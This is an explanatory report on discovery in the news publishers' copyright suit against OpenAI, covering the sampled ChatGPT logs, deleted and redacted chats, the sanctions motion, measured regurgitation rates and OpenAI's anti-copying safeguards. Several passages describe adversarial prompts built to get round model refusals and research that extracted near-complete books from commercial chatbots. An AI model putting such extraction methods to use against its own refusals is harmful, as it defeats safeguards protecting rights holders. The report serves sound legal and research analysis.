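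The ChatGPT logs resemble the wiretapped calls, so Judge Stein had to explain why the result should differ. He wrote that the people on those calls had a stronger claim to privacy because investigators had recorded them secretly and the wiretaps might have been illegal. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) quotes the order as saying that ChatGPT users "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. Nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep those conversations.

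This distinction only partly answers OpenAI. Few users can have expected a newspaper's experts to read their chats, and the appeals court in *Rajaratnam* had also said that the SEC had no right to irrelevant conversations even if the wiretaps were lawful. Relevance is probably the more important difference between the cases. Irrelevant calls would not have helped the SEC, but both judges in the OpenAI case found that ordinary chats could help to test the fair use defence.

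OpenAI also argued that Judge Wang should have chosen the least intrusive way to get the evidence, or at least explained why she rejected its search proposal. Judge Stein replied that OpenAI had cited no case requiring either. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Ashley Belanger, 2026) reports that he acknowledged her "failure to explain explicitly" why she rejected the proposal, but held that her reasons for ordering the full sample were sufficient.

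OpenAI relied on a federal rule that requires judges to limit discovery when a party can get the same evidence in a less burdensome way. But its plan would not have given the publishers the same evidence, because they would have received only the matching chats and some statistics, without the text they needed to check those statistics or to look for paraphrases that a word search had missed.

The judges decided only what evidence the publishers could examine. Neither found that OpenAI had infringed anyone's copyright or that the sample contained an infringing reply, and a log can be relevant enough for discovery but still prove very little. OpenAI could still use the same conversations to argue that copying is rare and that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

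OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company provided the logs under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case, and that it would continue to oppose uses of the logs that could further harm users' privacy.

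## Whether the 20 million logs represent how people use ChatGPT

In September 2024, a lawyer for the Times told Judge Wang that the purpose of Exhibit J was "not to demonstrate how your average user would use GPT", a remark OpenAI (2025) quoted in a brief. The 20 million logs are the main evidence of what average users do. An expert who wants to apply a count from the logs to the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI stores has to show that the sample resembles the rest.

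OpenAI's expert, the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, considers 20 million logs a statistically valid sample, according to The Decoder. The publishers say the sample was meant to represent all ChatGPT output as closely as possible, but they object that many chats had disappeared before the sample was drawn and that OpenAI then altered it. A larger sample would not correct either problem, because 120 million logs with the same kinds of chat missing would only estimate the same wrong rate more precisely.

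The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and chats in the Enterprise version that companies buy. Whichever side is right, the sample therefore can't show what people ask ChatGPT through a company's Enterprise account or how habits have changed since November 2024.

### 19 billion redactions

OpenAI handed over a first version of the sample on 15 December 2025. It had removed personal details with an AI tool, to which it had added extra layers of redaction. The tool made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. At a hearing a month later, Judge Wang called this "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust". It produced a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before fact discovery ended.

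The News Plaintiffs say the new version still hides many of their names and web addresses. That lowers any count that depends on those words, because a search for "nytimes.com" misses chats where the tool blanked out the address.

Redactions can also hide copied text, because de-identification removes people's names and news stories are full of them. If an expert counts only matches of at least 20 consecutive words, the search would miss a copied 30-word sentence with a mayor's name redacted in the middle, because neither half is long enough, even though the user saw the full sentence. The expert could allow for gaps, but would then pick up more chance matches.

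Both effects lower the count, but the publishers' public brief doesn't estimate by how much. OpenAI could help settle this by running the same searches on the original chats and reporting only the totals.

### Replaced chats and missing web searches

OpenAI also replaced some of the chats the publishers had selected. The News Plaintiffs say it replaced more than a million conversations, about 5% of the sample, because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They put the total at 10%, and at one point at more than two million conversations, but their two figures add up to about 1.7 million, or about 9%.

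Losing 9% of the sample would have little effect on an overall rate unless the lost chats were very unusual. If they had repeated news articles ten times as often as the others, the true rate would be about 1.8 times the measured one. For the true rate to be ten times the measured one, they would need to have repeated articles about a hundred times as often.

But the same loss could badly distort the count of one kind of conversation. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. If a million of the original 20 million had used the web, and the processing error had affected only those, it would have removed nearly three-quarters of them but less than 4% of the whole sample. Outsiders cannot tell whether anything like this happened, because the public brief has redactions covering the cause of the error, the conclusion of the publishers'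 expert and the share of the sample that uses web retrieval.

If the publishers are right, an estimate of how many articles ChatGPT fetched for all its users would be too low. A rate calculated only from the surviving web chats, such as how often an answer repeats a sentence from a fetched page, could still be accurate, as long as the error did not affect some websites more than others. There is little other data to check that rate against. OpenAI produced one more set of chats with web retrieval on 28 May 2026, but its description is redacted in the brief.

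### Deleted and temporary chats

ChatGPT users can delete a conversation or start a temporary one that ChatGPT will not save. OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable "30-day tables", then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage.

The News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, and destroyed billions more that users had deleted or chosen not to save. Deletion matters more here because OpenAI can still decompress a stored chat, as it did for the sample, but says it cannot recover a deleted one. The share of all conversations that OpenAI had deleted by March 2025 is redacted in the publishers' brief.

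Missing chats bias a count only if they differ from the ones that remain. In January 2025, Judge Wang imagined people deleting chats they had used to get round a paywall. If many people did this, the surviving logs would understate how often ChatGPT supplies paywalled articles. She declined then to make OpenAI keep everything, but on 13 May 2025, after the publishers asked again, she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Three days later, in an order that quoted her January example (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025), she asked the parties to propose a way to determine whether the chats marked for deletion differed from the others.

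OpenAI called the theory speculation. In its brief of 23 May, it argued that there was no evidence that people were using ChatGPT to bypass paywalls, or that those who did were more likely to delete their chats. It repeated its complaint about the publishers' manipulated prompts, one of which had threatened "thermonuclear war", and said there was no sign of anyone else using such methods. In an earlier request, OpenAI said it still held tens of billions of conversations and that the publishers had never tried to show these were unrepresentative. It also denied deleting any chats in response to the litigation.

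Judge Stein left the preservation order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

That was a reason to keep the evidence, not a finding about what it contained. The opposite is also plausible, because people may be quicker to delete a chat about an illness or a failing marriage than one about the news. The surviving logs would then contain a larger share of news than ChatGPT use as a whole, and a count from them would be too high.

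### The comparison of deleted and retained chats

The Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025), a draft from June 2025, describes a test proposed by OpenAI that would compare two random samples of five million records each, taken from US users' chats between 14 April and 14 May 2025. The control sample would include only chats that OpenAI would normally keep, while the test sample would come from all chats, including deleted and temporary ones. OpenAI would search the users' prompts in both samples for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", then give the publishers the number of hits for each term. More hits in the test sample would suggest that people were deleting chats that mattered to the case.

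The design could miss a real difference because ordinary retained chats would probably make up most of the test sample too. Suppose users deleted 10% of their chats, and those chats were twice as likely to mention a paywall. If 50 chats in the control sample mentioned one, about 55 in the test sample would, and chance could easily produce that gap. A sample of five million deleted chats alone would have about 100. OpenAI would also search only prompts, so it would miss a user who pasted in a headline and asked for the rest of the story without naming the newspaper.

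It is unclear whether Judge Wang adopted the draft unchanged. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI did run a comparison on the 30-day tables, but the result is redacted in the publishers' brief. Even with a weak design, that result would be better evidence than either side's guess about why people delete chats.

The parties also dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. In February 2026, Judge Wang referred to an "ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". The publishers point to the million or more chats that disappeared after the publishers had selected them for the sample. They say that OpenAI's engineer Vincent Monaco admitted in testimony that the company had considered complying, decided it would be hard and taken no steps. Much of that testimony is redacted in the public brief, so readers have to rely mainly on the publishers' paraphrase.

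OpenAI gave a different account at the time. The June 2025 draft refers to consumer chats that OpenAI "has segregated and preserved" because of the order. Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation* reports that the company said it had taken steps to comply, but would need "a massive project" to rebuild parts of its data systems before it could comply fully. OpenAI may have kept new chats in its 30-day tables while older ones continued to disappear from long-term storage, the source of the sample. That would reconcile the two accounts, but would not excuse the loss of chats that OpenAI knew the publishers had selected.

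### Project Giraffe and the 88 million older chats

Project Giraffe is OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation. *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs describe it as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs. The News Plaintiffs say the work began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch. They say the staff built tools to search the training data for the publishers' articles, strip personal details from ChatGPT conversations and run tests that OpenAI called evaluations. In one exercise, the staff used a set likelihood as a cutoff to keep only the Times articles that a model seemed likely to repeat. By June 2023 they had collected 78 million de-identified conversations.

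The publishers asked for this dataset in June 2025, before they knew what was in it. That month, OpenAI's lawyers told them they were "mistaken" to believe that another Giraffe dataset contained an analysis of regurgitation in real chats. In February 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to answer questions about the project. On 9 March, she ordered it to produce 88 million conversations, made up of the 78 million and a separate set of 10 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as "recently discovered". But in May, OpenAI told the publishers that the set of 78 million had been available since April 2025 on the computer where they inspected training data. OpenAI had spent part of that time opposing production, partly on privacy grounds.

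OpenAI had also argued that the older chats were "non-representative" and useless to the case. In the same letter, it said they came from the same body of data as the sample of 20 million logs. Both statements can be true, because engineers can pick an unrepresentative set of chats from a representative pool.

The public filings do not explain how the Giraffe staff chose their 78 million chats, which determines what a comparison with the 20 million sample could show. The sample begins in December 2022, and the staff had their chats by June 2023, so the two sets may overlap by up to half a year. If the staff chose at random, an expert could compare the rates of copied text in the shared months. A much lower rate in the 20 million would support the publishers' claim that deletions and replacements had skewed the sample, while similar rates would be good evidence for OpenAI. If the staff instead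 chose chats that looked likely to contain copied text, the comparison would show little about how common copying was.

The 88 million chats involve no web retrieval, so they can help only with text that a model memorised in training. The main sample of 20 million logs runs from about a year before the Times's suit to almost a year after it. MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In* quotes a memo in which the publishers say that OpenAI added "blocks and filters" aimed at their works after they sued. If these worked, a single average for the whole period would understate how often ChatGPT repeated articles before the filters were added and overstate how often it did so afterwards. An expert can avoid this by giving separate rates for before and after the filters were added.

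### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs and the training data. Part of the motion concerns spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), Robin Feldman, a professor at UC Law San Francisco, called such a motion an unusual step.

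The News Plaintiffs' main accusation is that OpenAI hid its ability to search ChatGPT logs. As evidence, they cite Project Giraffe, OpenAI's search for the Exhibit J exchanges, and the comparison of deleted chats. Early in the case, they asked Judge Wang to make OpenAI search each month's logs before deleting or compressing them. They now argue that OpenAI defeated that request with a false statement, and that a sample might never have been necessary.

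OpenAI had replied to parts of this before the motion. In 2025 it told the court that the Giraffe tool did not work in a way that matched the publishers' request. In early 2026 its lawyer said the Giraffe evaluations were meant to answer a different but closely related question, and the company said it could not search "all its outputs for any training data".

Monaco's May 2025 declaration covered any search of "a large dataset of output logs". By any ordinary standard that includes 78 million chats, although searching 78 million prepared chats is different from searching tens of billions in compressed storage. Whether that statement was false depends on what the Giraffe tools could do. Monaco discussed the tools on 8 April 2026, in a second round of questioning. Judge Wang had ordered it because Monaco was poorly prepared for the first. Most of his answers are blacked out in the public brief.

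The publishers want five remedies:

1. OpenAI may not rely on the 20 million sample for any purpose.
2. The court finds that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" grounding on the publishers' articles and regurgitation of them, or would have shown this if OpenAI had produced them properly.
3. OpenAI may not argue otherwise.
4. The judge tells the jury about these findings and that they are binding.
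5. OpenAI pays the publishers' lawyers, experts and other costs of obtaining the evidence.

As an alternative basis for these remedies, the publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying logs on purpose. They want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of them.

The publishers would still use the sample themselves, but they say they would present it as evidence of how ChatGPT works and uses their articles, not as representative. These positions can be consistent, because one chat in which ChatGPT copies an article proves that copying happened, even if the sample is useless for estimating how often. But OpenAI would lose its best evidence of everyday use, while the publishers could still show the jury the most damaging examples. A judge could instead admit the whole sample and let the experts argue about its flaws.

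The proposed finding of "substantial and systematic" copying goes much further, because the court would be establishing by order what the experts are trying to measure. Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to treat a fact as proved when a party has disobeyed a discovery order. When electronic records have been lost, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the harm, unless the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. If the loss was intended, the judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to that party.

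The publishers infer that intent because OpenAI kept deleting chats while telling the court that it could not search the logs. OpenAI's more innocent explanation is that it was following its privacy policy and its users' instructions. That explanation is more plausible for chats deleted before May 2025 than for those deleted while the preservation order applied.

The publishers rely on *Channel One Russia Worldwide v. Infomir*, a 2019 case from the same court, to support the ban on using the sample. Russian broadcasters had accused a company of retransmitting their channel but withheld a key computer file for more than two years, and the court barred them from using it. The publishers consider OpenAI's conduct worse because the broadcasters eventually handed over the missing evidence. The comparison is weaker for the roughly 91% of the sample that OpenAI did not replace, because the publishers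 have those chats, though they received a usable version only a week before fact discovery ended.

OpenAI filed its opposition to the sanctions motion in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes the company calling the motion an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI also defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on what it considers one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It accused the publishers of mischaracterising events and treating routine discovery practices as misconduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). In July, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri had called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy, O'Brien and Noveck report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction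 OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026).

OpenAI can fairly cite the cost of producing the logs to answer the charge that it simply obstructed the case, but that cost does not explain why selected chats disappeared or what caused the processing error. OpenAI may have redacted heavily to protect users' privacy, but redacting a newspaper's web address does little to protect them.

Microsoft also responded, although the publishers do not accuse it of losing evidence. MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'* (2026) quotes Microsoft's concern about a "significant risk of spillover prejudice". If the judge told jurors to accept that ChatGPT copied articles systematically, they might hold that against Microsoft too.

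In March 2026, Judge Wang postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions when she ordered OpenAI to produce the 88 million chats. No ruling on the July motion had appeared by 5 December, and the publishers are holding back their claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs until the court decides that motion.

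## How often ChatGPT reproduces news articles

Experts for both sides searched the chats for copied articles, and by OpenAI's account they all found very few. OpenAI's expert compared the 20 million conversations with the works at issue and found 24 in which ChatGPT repeated an article word for word, or 1.2 in a million. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief filed in September, which also lists rates from the publishers' own experts, some slightly lower and others much lower.

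### The counts from real conversations

OpenAI's lawyers give the publishers' results only as percentages. The table shows how many cases each rate would represent in the 20 million sampled conversations and in all 108 million that OpenAI had to produce.

| Whose expert | Rate | Cases in 20 million | Cases in 108 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 | 130 |
| The Times and Daily News | 0.00011% | 22 | 119 |
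| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 | 22 |
| CIR | 0.000008% | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The rates for CIR and The Intercept cannot come from the 20 million sample alone, because neither gives a whole number of conversations in a sample that size. They are consistent with the larger pool, where they would mean about nine cases for CIR and two for The Intercept. They are also consistent with the 88 million older chats alone, where they would mean seven and two. The rate for the Times and the Daily News group must come from the 20 million sample, because in the larger pool it would mean about 119 cases, more than the 68 that OpenAI says both sides' opening expert reports alleged in total.

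Each publisher's expert presumably looked only for that publisher's articles, so The Intercept's low rate partly reflects its small archive. If the Ziff Davis rate also comes from the 20 million sample, the publishers' experts found about 26 cases in it in total, not counting any for CIR or The Intercept. OpenAI's expert found 24, so the two sides seem to agree on roughly how many matches the sample contains, though they may not have identified all the same conversations.

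The publishers have not publicly offered a higher count. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the 76-page brief they filed on 23 October. The summary covers arguments about the purpose of the copying, the burden of proof and the supposed licence, but gives no competing count. The full brief is under seal. OpenAI repeated its count of 24 in its own opposition, also filed on 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

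In their sanctions motion, the publishers ask for a finding of "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. To defend that request, they must argue that the sample is badly skewed or rely on grounding, which these rates do not measure.

A count of 24 has a fairly wide margin of error. If cases occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a sample follows the Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for the true average is about 15 to 36 cases, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million conversations. At the observed rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 cases, with a range of roughly 8,000 to 18,000. OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations. The calculation accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that the sample resembles the rest of the conversations, which the publishers dispute.

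OpenAI can fairly call regurgitation rare, even though it occurs in many thousands of conversations. The rate will matter more to a judge who asks what ChatGPT is mainly for, while the total will matter more to a copyright owner who claims for each copied article.

The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per conversation or per reply. The 20 million conversations contain 95 million replies, or nearly five each, according to OpenAI's brief in the book authors' case (OpenAI, 2026). Its expert found 14 replies that repeated one of the authors' 212 books, which OpenAI reports as 0.00007% by dividing by the number of conversations. Dividing by the number of replies instead lowers the book rate to about 0.000015% and the news rate to about one reply in four million.

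The passages were short. OpenAI gives two figures for the longest, 29 words and 43 words, apparently from different experts' counts. Forty-three words is about 4% of a 1,000-word article. In the book search, 12 of the 14 passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Neither the news counts nor the book search turned up a user who received anything like a whole article or chapter, or the long recitations in the Times's Exhibit J.

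A rate per conversation depends heavily on what people ask for. Someone who wants help with a cover letter will not receive a newspaper article, even if the model has memorized one. If 2,000 of the 20 million users had asked ChatGPT for the text of a particular article, 24 cases would mean that it complied a little over 1% of the time. OpenAI's lawyers write that people do not use ChatGPT to get copies of old articles and that its models refuse such requests. Either would explain a low rate, but only the refusals would show that OpenAI's safeguards work. An expert would have to count the requests as well as the copies to tell the two explanations apart, and OpenAI's public brief does not include a count of requests.

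### How a search for copied text works

Comparing 95 million replies with 10.8 million articles one pair at a time would take about a quadrillion comparisons. Programs avoid this with the n-gram searches mentioned earlier. OpenAI's lawyers do not describe their expert's method in the public brief, but such a search usually goes like this:

1. The program reduces articles and replies to plain words, without capitals or punctuation.
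2. It cuts each article into every possible run of, say, 16 consecutive words, and puts the runs into an index. An article of 1,000 words has 985 of them, because each run starts one word after the last.
3. It cuts each reply in the same way and looks up every run in the index.
4. When neighbouring runs match, it joins them into one passage. A copied passage of 43 words shows up as 28 overlapping matches.
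5. The expert removes matches that do not count as copying by the model, such as text the user had pasted in.

The result depends largely on how long a matching passage must be to count. A five-word minimum would pick up phrases such as "at the end of the day" in millions of replies that weren't copied from articles, but a long minimum would miss real copying. If the longest passage in one expert's count was 29 words, as OpenAI's wording suggests, a 30-word minimum would have reduced that expert's count to zero.

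A long match between two texts isn't always infringement. Hundreds of newspapers may print the same statement from a senator, for example, and none of them owns the senator's words. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group therefore removed quotations before comparing their archives with the defendants' copies. They then asked for judgment only on articles that shared a run of 16 words with the copy and had at least 80% of their three-word sequences appear in it.

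The two conditions detect different kinds of copying. If every sixteenth word of an article were changed, a search for matching 16-word runs would find nothing, even though nearly 94% of the words and about 81% of the three-word sequences would be the same.

Ziff Davis compared texts using two measures that ignore word order. Containment is the share of the article's distinct words that also appear in the other text. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Ziff Davis counted an article as an exact match if containment reached 95%, and as a revised version if containment reached 80% and Jaccard similarity was above 50%.

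The second measure, Jaccard similarity, helps rule out very long texts, which contain most common words anyway. For example, an article might have 300 different words. A text with 500 different words, including 285 of the article's, would have a containment of 95% and a Jaccard similarity of 55%, so it would probably be a version of the article. A text with 5,000 different words could have the same containment, but its Jaccard similarity would be under 6%.

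These tests work for finding whole articles in training data but not for checking chat replies, because a reply that repeats two sentences of a long article would fail all of them. To find short copied passages, an expert has to use something closer to the 16-word test alone and accept more false matches.

None of these methods finds close paraphrase reliably. Suppose a reporter writes, "The council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday night to close the swimming pool that three generations of children had learned to swim in." ChatGPT might write, "On Tuesday night, councillors voted 7–2 to shut the pool where three generations of children learned to swim." Anyone may repeat the vote and the date because they are facts, but the reporter chose the detail about the children, and ChatGPT keeps it almost word for word. The longest run of words the two sentences share is four, so even a reply that rewrote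 an entire article this way would count as zero.

A language model could look for such paraphrases, but they are probably so rare that most of the replies it flagged would be false alarms. A model that wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand would flag about 95,000 of the 95 million replies by mistake, and people would have to read them. OpenAI's public brief contains no count of close paraphrases by either side. Its lawyers note that each claim that a reply is too similar to an article would need its own analysis. The rates in the table therefore do not measure close paraphrasing, one of the publishers' main complaints.

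### Why the Copilot count is so much higher

Microsoft's figures show how far the choice of chats and the definition of a match can move a count. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that an expert hired by the publishers examined 8.2 million Copilot conversations. In 59,545 of them the expert found at least 16 words in common with news content that Microsoft had used for grounding. That is 0.73%, or about one conversation in 138, which is roughly 6,000 times the ChatGPT rate. (The 16 words must be consecutive for the figure to mean much, since any two texts of a few paragraphs share 16 ordinary words.)

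Microsoft says that the 8.2 million Copilot conversations were chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites, whereas the ChatGPT sample was meant to represent all kinds of use. A conversation that mentions nytimes.com is far more likely than a random one to involve a Times article, so the difference between the samples doesn't show that Copilot copies 6,000 times as often. Nobody can turn the 59,545 into a rate for Copilot as a whole without knowing how many Copilot conversations there were in total.

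The two counts also measure different acts. The Copilot expert compared the chats with text that the system had fetched to answer the question, so the model had the words in its input as it wrote. Repeating a sentence from fetched text is much easier than recalling one from training. A headline and a one-line extract under a link could alone total 16 words. ChatGPT used web pages in only some of the 20 million conversations, and OpenAI's lawyers do not explain whether their expert's 24 cases include text copied from pages fetched by Browse.

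Other Copilot figures are much smaller. CIR's expert found 51 cases of what Microsoft calls "substantial overlap" with CIR's reporting. For books, Microsoft counted only matches of at least 30 words and found 24 replies, which drew on 10 of the 212 books. The gap between 59,545 and 24 is due partly to the longer minimum and partly to Copilot fetching news pages far more readily than the text of novels. Abu-Fadel's report does not include a count of news matches of at least 30 words in the same 8.2 million chats, so it is unclear how many of the 59,545 are longer than a sentence.

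Microsoft argues that low numbers are even more impressive in chats selected for mentioning the publishers. That argument is reasonable for the longer matches with news articles but weak for books, because people who mention a newspaper's website are no more likely than anyone else to receive a page of a novel.

The 59,545 conversations are useful to the publishers regardless of how often ChatGPT copies articles overall. If even a tenth of them repeat a reporter's sentences, the publishers have nearly 6,000 examples of the kind of copying that the ChatGPT experts found only a few dozen times. Abu-Fadel reports that Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, rejects Microsoft's reading of the logs and says the companies used Times journalism to build products that can replace it.

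### What stops ChatGPT from repeating its training text

Models can memorise text because training does not separate patterns of language from particular passages. OpenAI's lawyers cite the Gettysburg Address as an example. A model trained on thousands of documents containing "four score and seven years ago" learns to continue the phrase as it would a common idiom. If a passage from a news article appears on hundreds of websites, the model may memorise it too. On this account, a wire story that many newspapers carried, or a famous investigation that others quoted at length, is more likely to be memorised than a town council report that appeared once.

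OpenAI describes safeguards at four points. The first is before training, when it removes duplicate text. It had begun doing this by 2019 with GPT-2, extended it to near-duplicates for GPT-3, and later looked for individual passages that recur across many documents, such as lines that book reviewers often quote.

Training avoids returning to the same excerpt until the model has worked through the rest of the data. Two standard techniques also make the model less likely to rely on quirks of individual documents. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, and weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero unless the data keep pushing them away.

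After pretraining, OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted text. Its lawyers say this training is "enormously successful" in internal tests and improved through 2023 and 2024, but they give no refusal rate.

The last safeguard checks replies as the model writes them. OpenAI could not compare every reply with trillions of words of training text, so it uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether something is on a list. For each listed sequence of words, the program calculates several positions in a long row of bits and switches those bits on. To check new text, it calculates positions in the same way and looks at the bits there. If all of them are on, the sequence is almost certainly on the list, while any bit that is off rules it out. With ten bits for each listed sequence and seven positions, fewer than 1% of unlisted sequences would be wrongly flagged.

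The filter can block only text on a list that OpenAI compiled by running internal tests to find sequences its models were prone to repeat. It would miss memorised text that the tests had not found, and it might miss a listed passage with a word changed. The News Plaintiffs connect the filter to Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation, but their account of what OpenAI did with it after the Times sued is redacted.

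OpenAI says that when ChatGPT uses Browse, the model restricts how many words from any single source can appear in a reply, which would help explain why the longest matches are short.

A low count of copied passages is good evidence that users rarely receive them, but much weaker evidence that the models contain no copies. Refusals and a filter would keep the count low even if a model had memorised a great deal. The need for such a filter suggests that some memorised text remains after the earlier steps.

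The 88 million older chats, which predate the filter, appear to contain copying at a lower rate than the 20 million, which is rough evidence that the filter was not the main safeguard. The 68 alleged cases in all 108 million conversations come to 0.6 per million, about half the rate that OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million. If at least 24 of the 68 come from the 20 million, the older chats contain at most 44, or 0.5 per million. Books follow the same pattern, with 14 cases in the 20 million sample and 31 in the whole pool.

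This suggests that the filter was not the main reason for the low rate, and that few users asked for such text or the models already refused. But different experts made these counts, perhaps with different rules. The older chats contain no replies based on fetched pages, so if some of the 24 cases came from Browse, the two counts cover different kinds of replies. The publishers' experts also had little time to examine the older logs.

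### Deliberate attempts to extract articles

Experts for both sides also tested the models with their own prompts. This removes the uncertainty about what users asked, but the results depend on how hard the tester tries to get the model to reproduce articles.

OpenAI's expert began with a test closer to ordinary use. He chose 710 of the asserted works at random, submitted prompts about them to the models at issue in the case, and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 replies. The number of articles matters more than the number of replies, because the nearly 100 replies for each article were hardly independent of each other. With no matches among 710 randomly chosen articles, the true share that would produce one could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence, or about 45,000 of 10.8 million works. The test shows that the models do not reproduce a typical article in response to prompts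 of this kind, but it could easily have missed a small group of heavily quoted articles.

He then tried to make ChatGPT reproduce 19 articles, one from each outlet, using more than 9,400 adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals. On average, ChatGPT repeated 2.3% of an article. OpenAI's lawyers say that "no ordinary user would conceive of" such techniques.

An average over 19 articles doesn't show how the repeated text was distributed among them. ChatGPT might have repeated about 2% of each article, which would look like scattered phrases, or 44% of one and nothing of the others, which would mean it had memorised nearly half of that article. Taking one article from each outlet also gives the Pioneer Press as much weight as the Times, which owns more than half of the asserted works.

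The publishers' tests were far larger. According to OpenAI, experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts and had access to models the public cannot use and settings available only through the API. They obtained part of the text of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works and, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of each of these works.

These shares are small, as OpenAI says, but they represent a large number of articles. The Times alone has about six million asserted works, so if the true share is close to 2.6%, the experts recovered text from more than 150,000 of them. The share would be higher if they had divided only by articles the models were trained on, since a model cannot have memorised an article that was not in its training data. The publishers' own experts trace 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works to that data. If the same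 ratio holds for these three publishers, and all the recovered text came from traced works, the share rises to about 4.5%.

OpenAI's 2.3% average appears to cover all 19 articles in its test, while the publishers' 4.4% covers only articles from which their experts recovered some text. Averaged over all the works, the publishers' experts recovered about 0.1% of the text, so OpenAI's expert recovered roughly 20 times as much of each article on average.

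The likely reason is the number of prompts per article. He used about 500, while 250 million prompts spread over some 10 million works come to about 25 each. The methods differed in other ways, and 19 articles are too few for a firm comparison. Still, the difference suggests that the publishers' result is a minimum and that more prompts per article would have produced more text.

The authors' expert got a similar result with books. He used more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which supplied an excerpt from a book and told the model to continue. The longest unbroken passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. This is only 0.62% of the novel, as OpenAI points out, but it is longer than most newspaper articles.

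Like Exhibit J, such tests can prove that a model has memorised a passage, but not how often real users receive one. A model would not produce 1,899 words of a published novel by chance. Matches of 16 or 20 words are more likely to be luck or stock phrases, so a careful expert would run the same test on articles published after the model's training ended to see how many matches to expect by chance. Failure to extract a passage does not prove that the model hasn't memorised it.

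### Independent research on memorised text

Researchers have found that memorisation varies widely between models and between works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed et al., 2025) tested models whose parameters anyone can download. The largest models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and an average over all the books would have hidden this.

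Commercial chatbots are harder to test because researchers see only their replies, after any refusals and filters. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 77% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recovered 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. This supports OpenAI's claim that its safeguards work better than most, although GPT-4.1 is not one of the models in the lawsuit. The test did not measure how much of the book GPT-4.1 would have produced without those safeguards.

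*Harry Potter* is also an extreme case, since fans and reviewers have copied passages of it all over the web. Freeman, Rippe, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, which tested whether several companies' models would reproduce news articles. They found that OpenAI's models were less prone to do so than models from Meta, Mistral and Anthropic, and that memorisation rose sharply in models with more than 100 billion parameters. GPT-4 has well over ten times that many by the estimate that the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation cited, so its parameters could hold considerably more of the publishers' text than its users have ever seen.

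## Whether users read paywalled articles through ChatGPT

The longest passage of news text that any expert reported finding in the ChatGPT logs was 43 words, so neither side has publicly identified a user who received a whole subscriber-only article word for word. But a good summary may be enough for someone who wants to avoid paying, and a search for copied text would miss such summaries.

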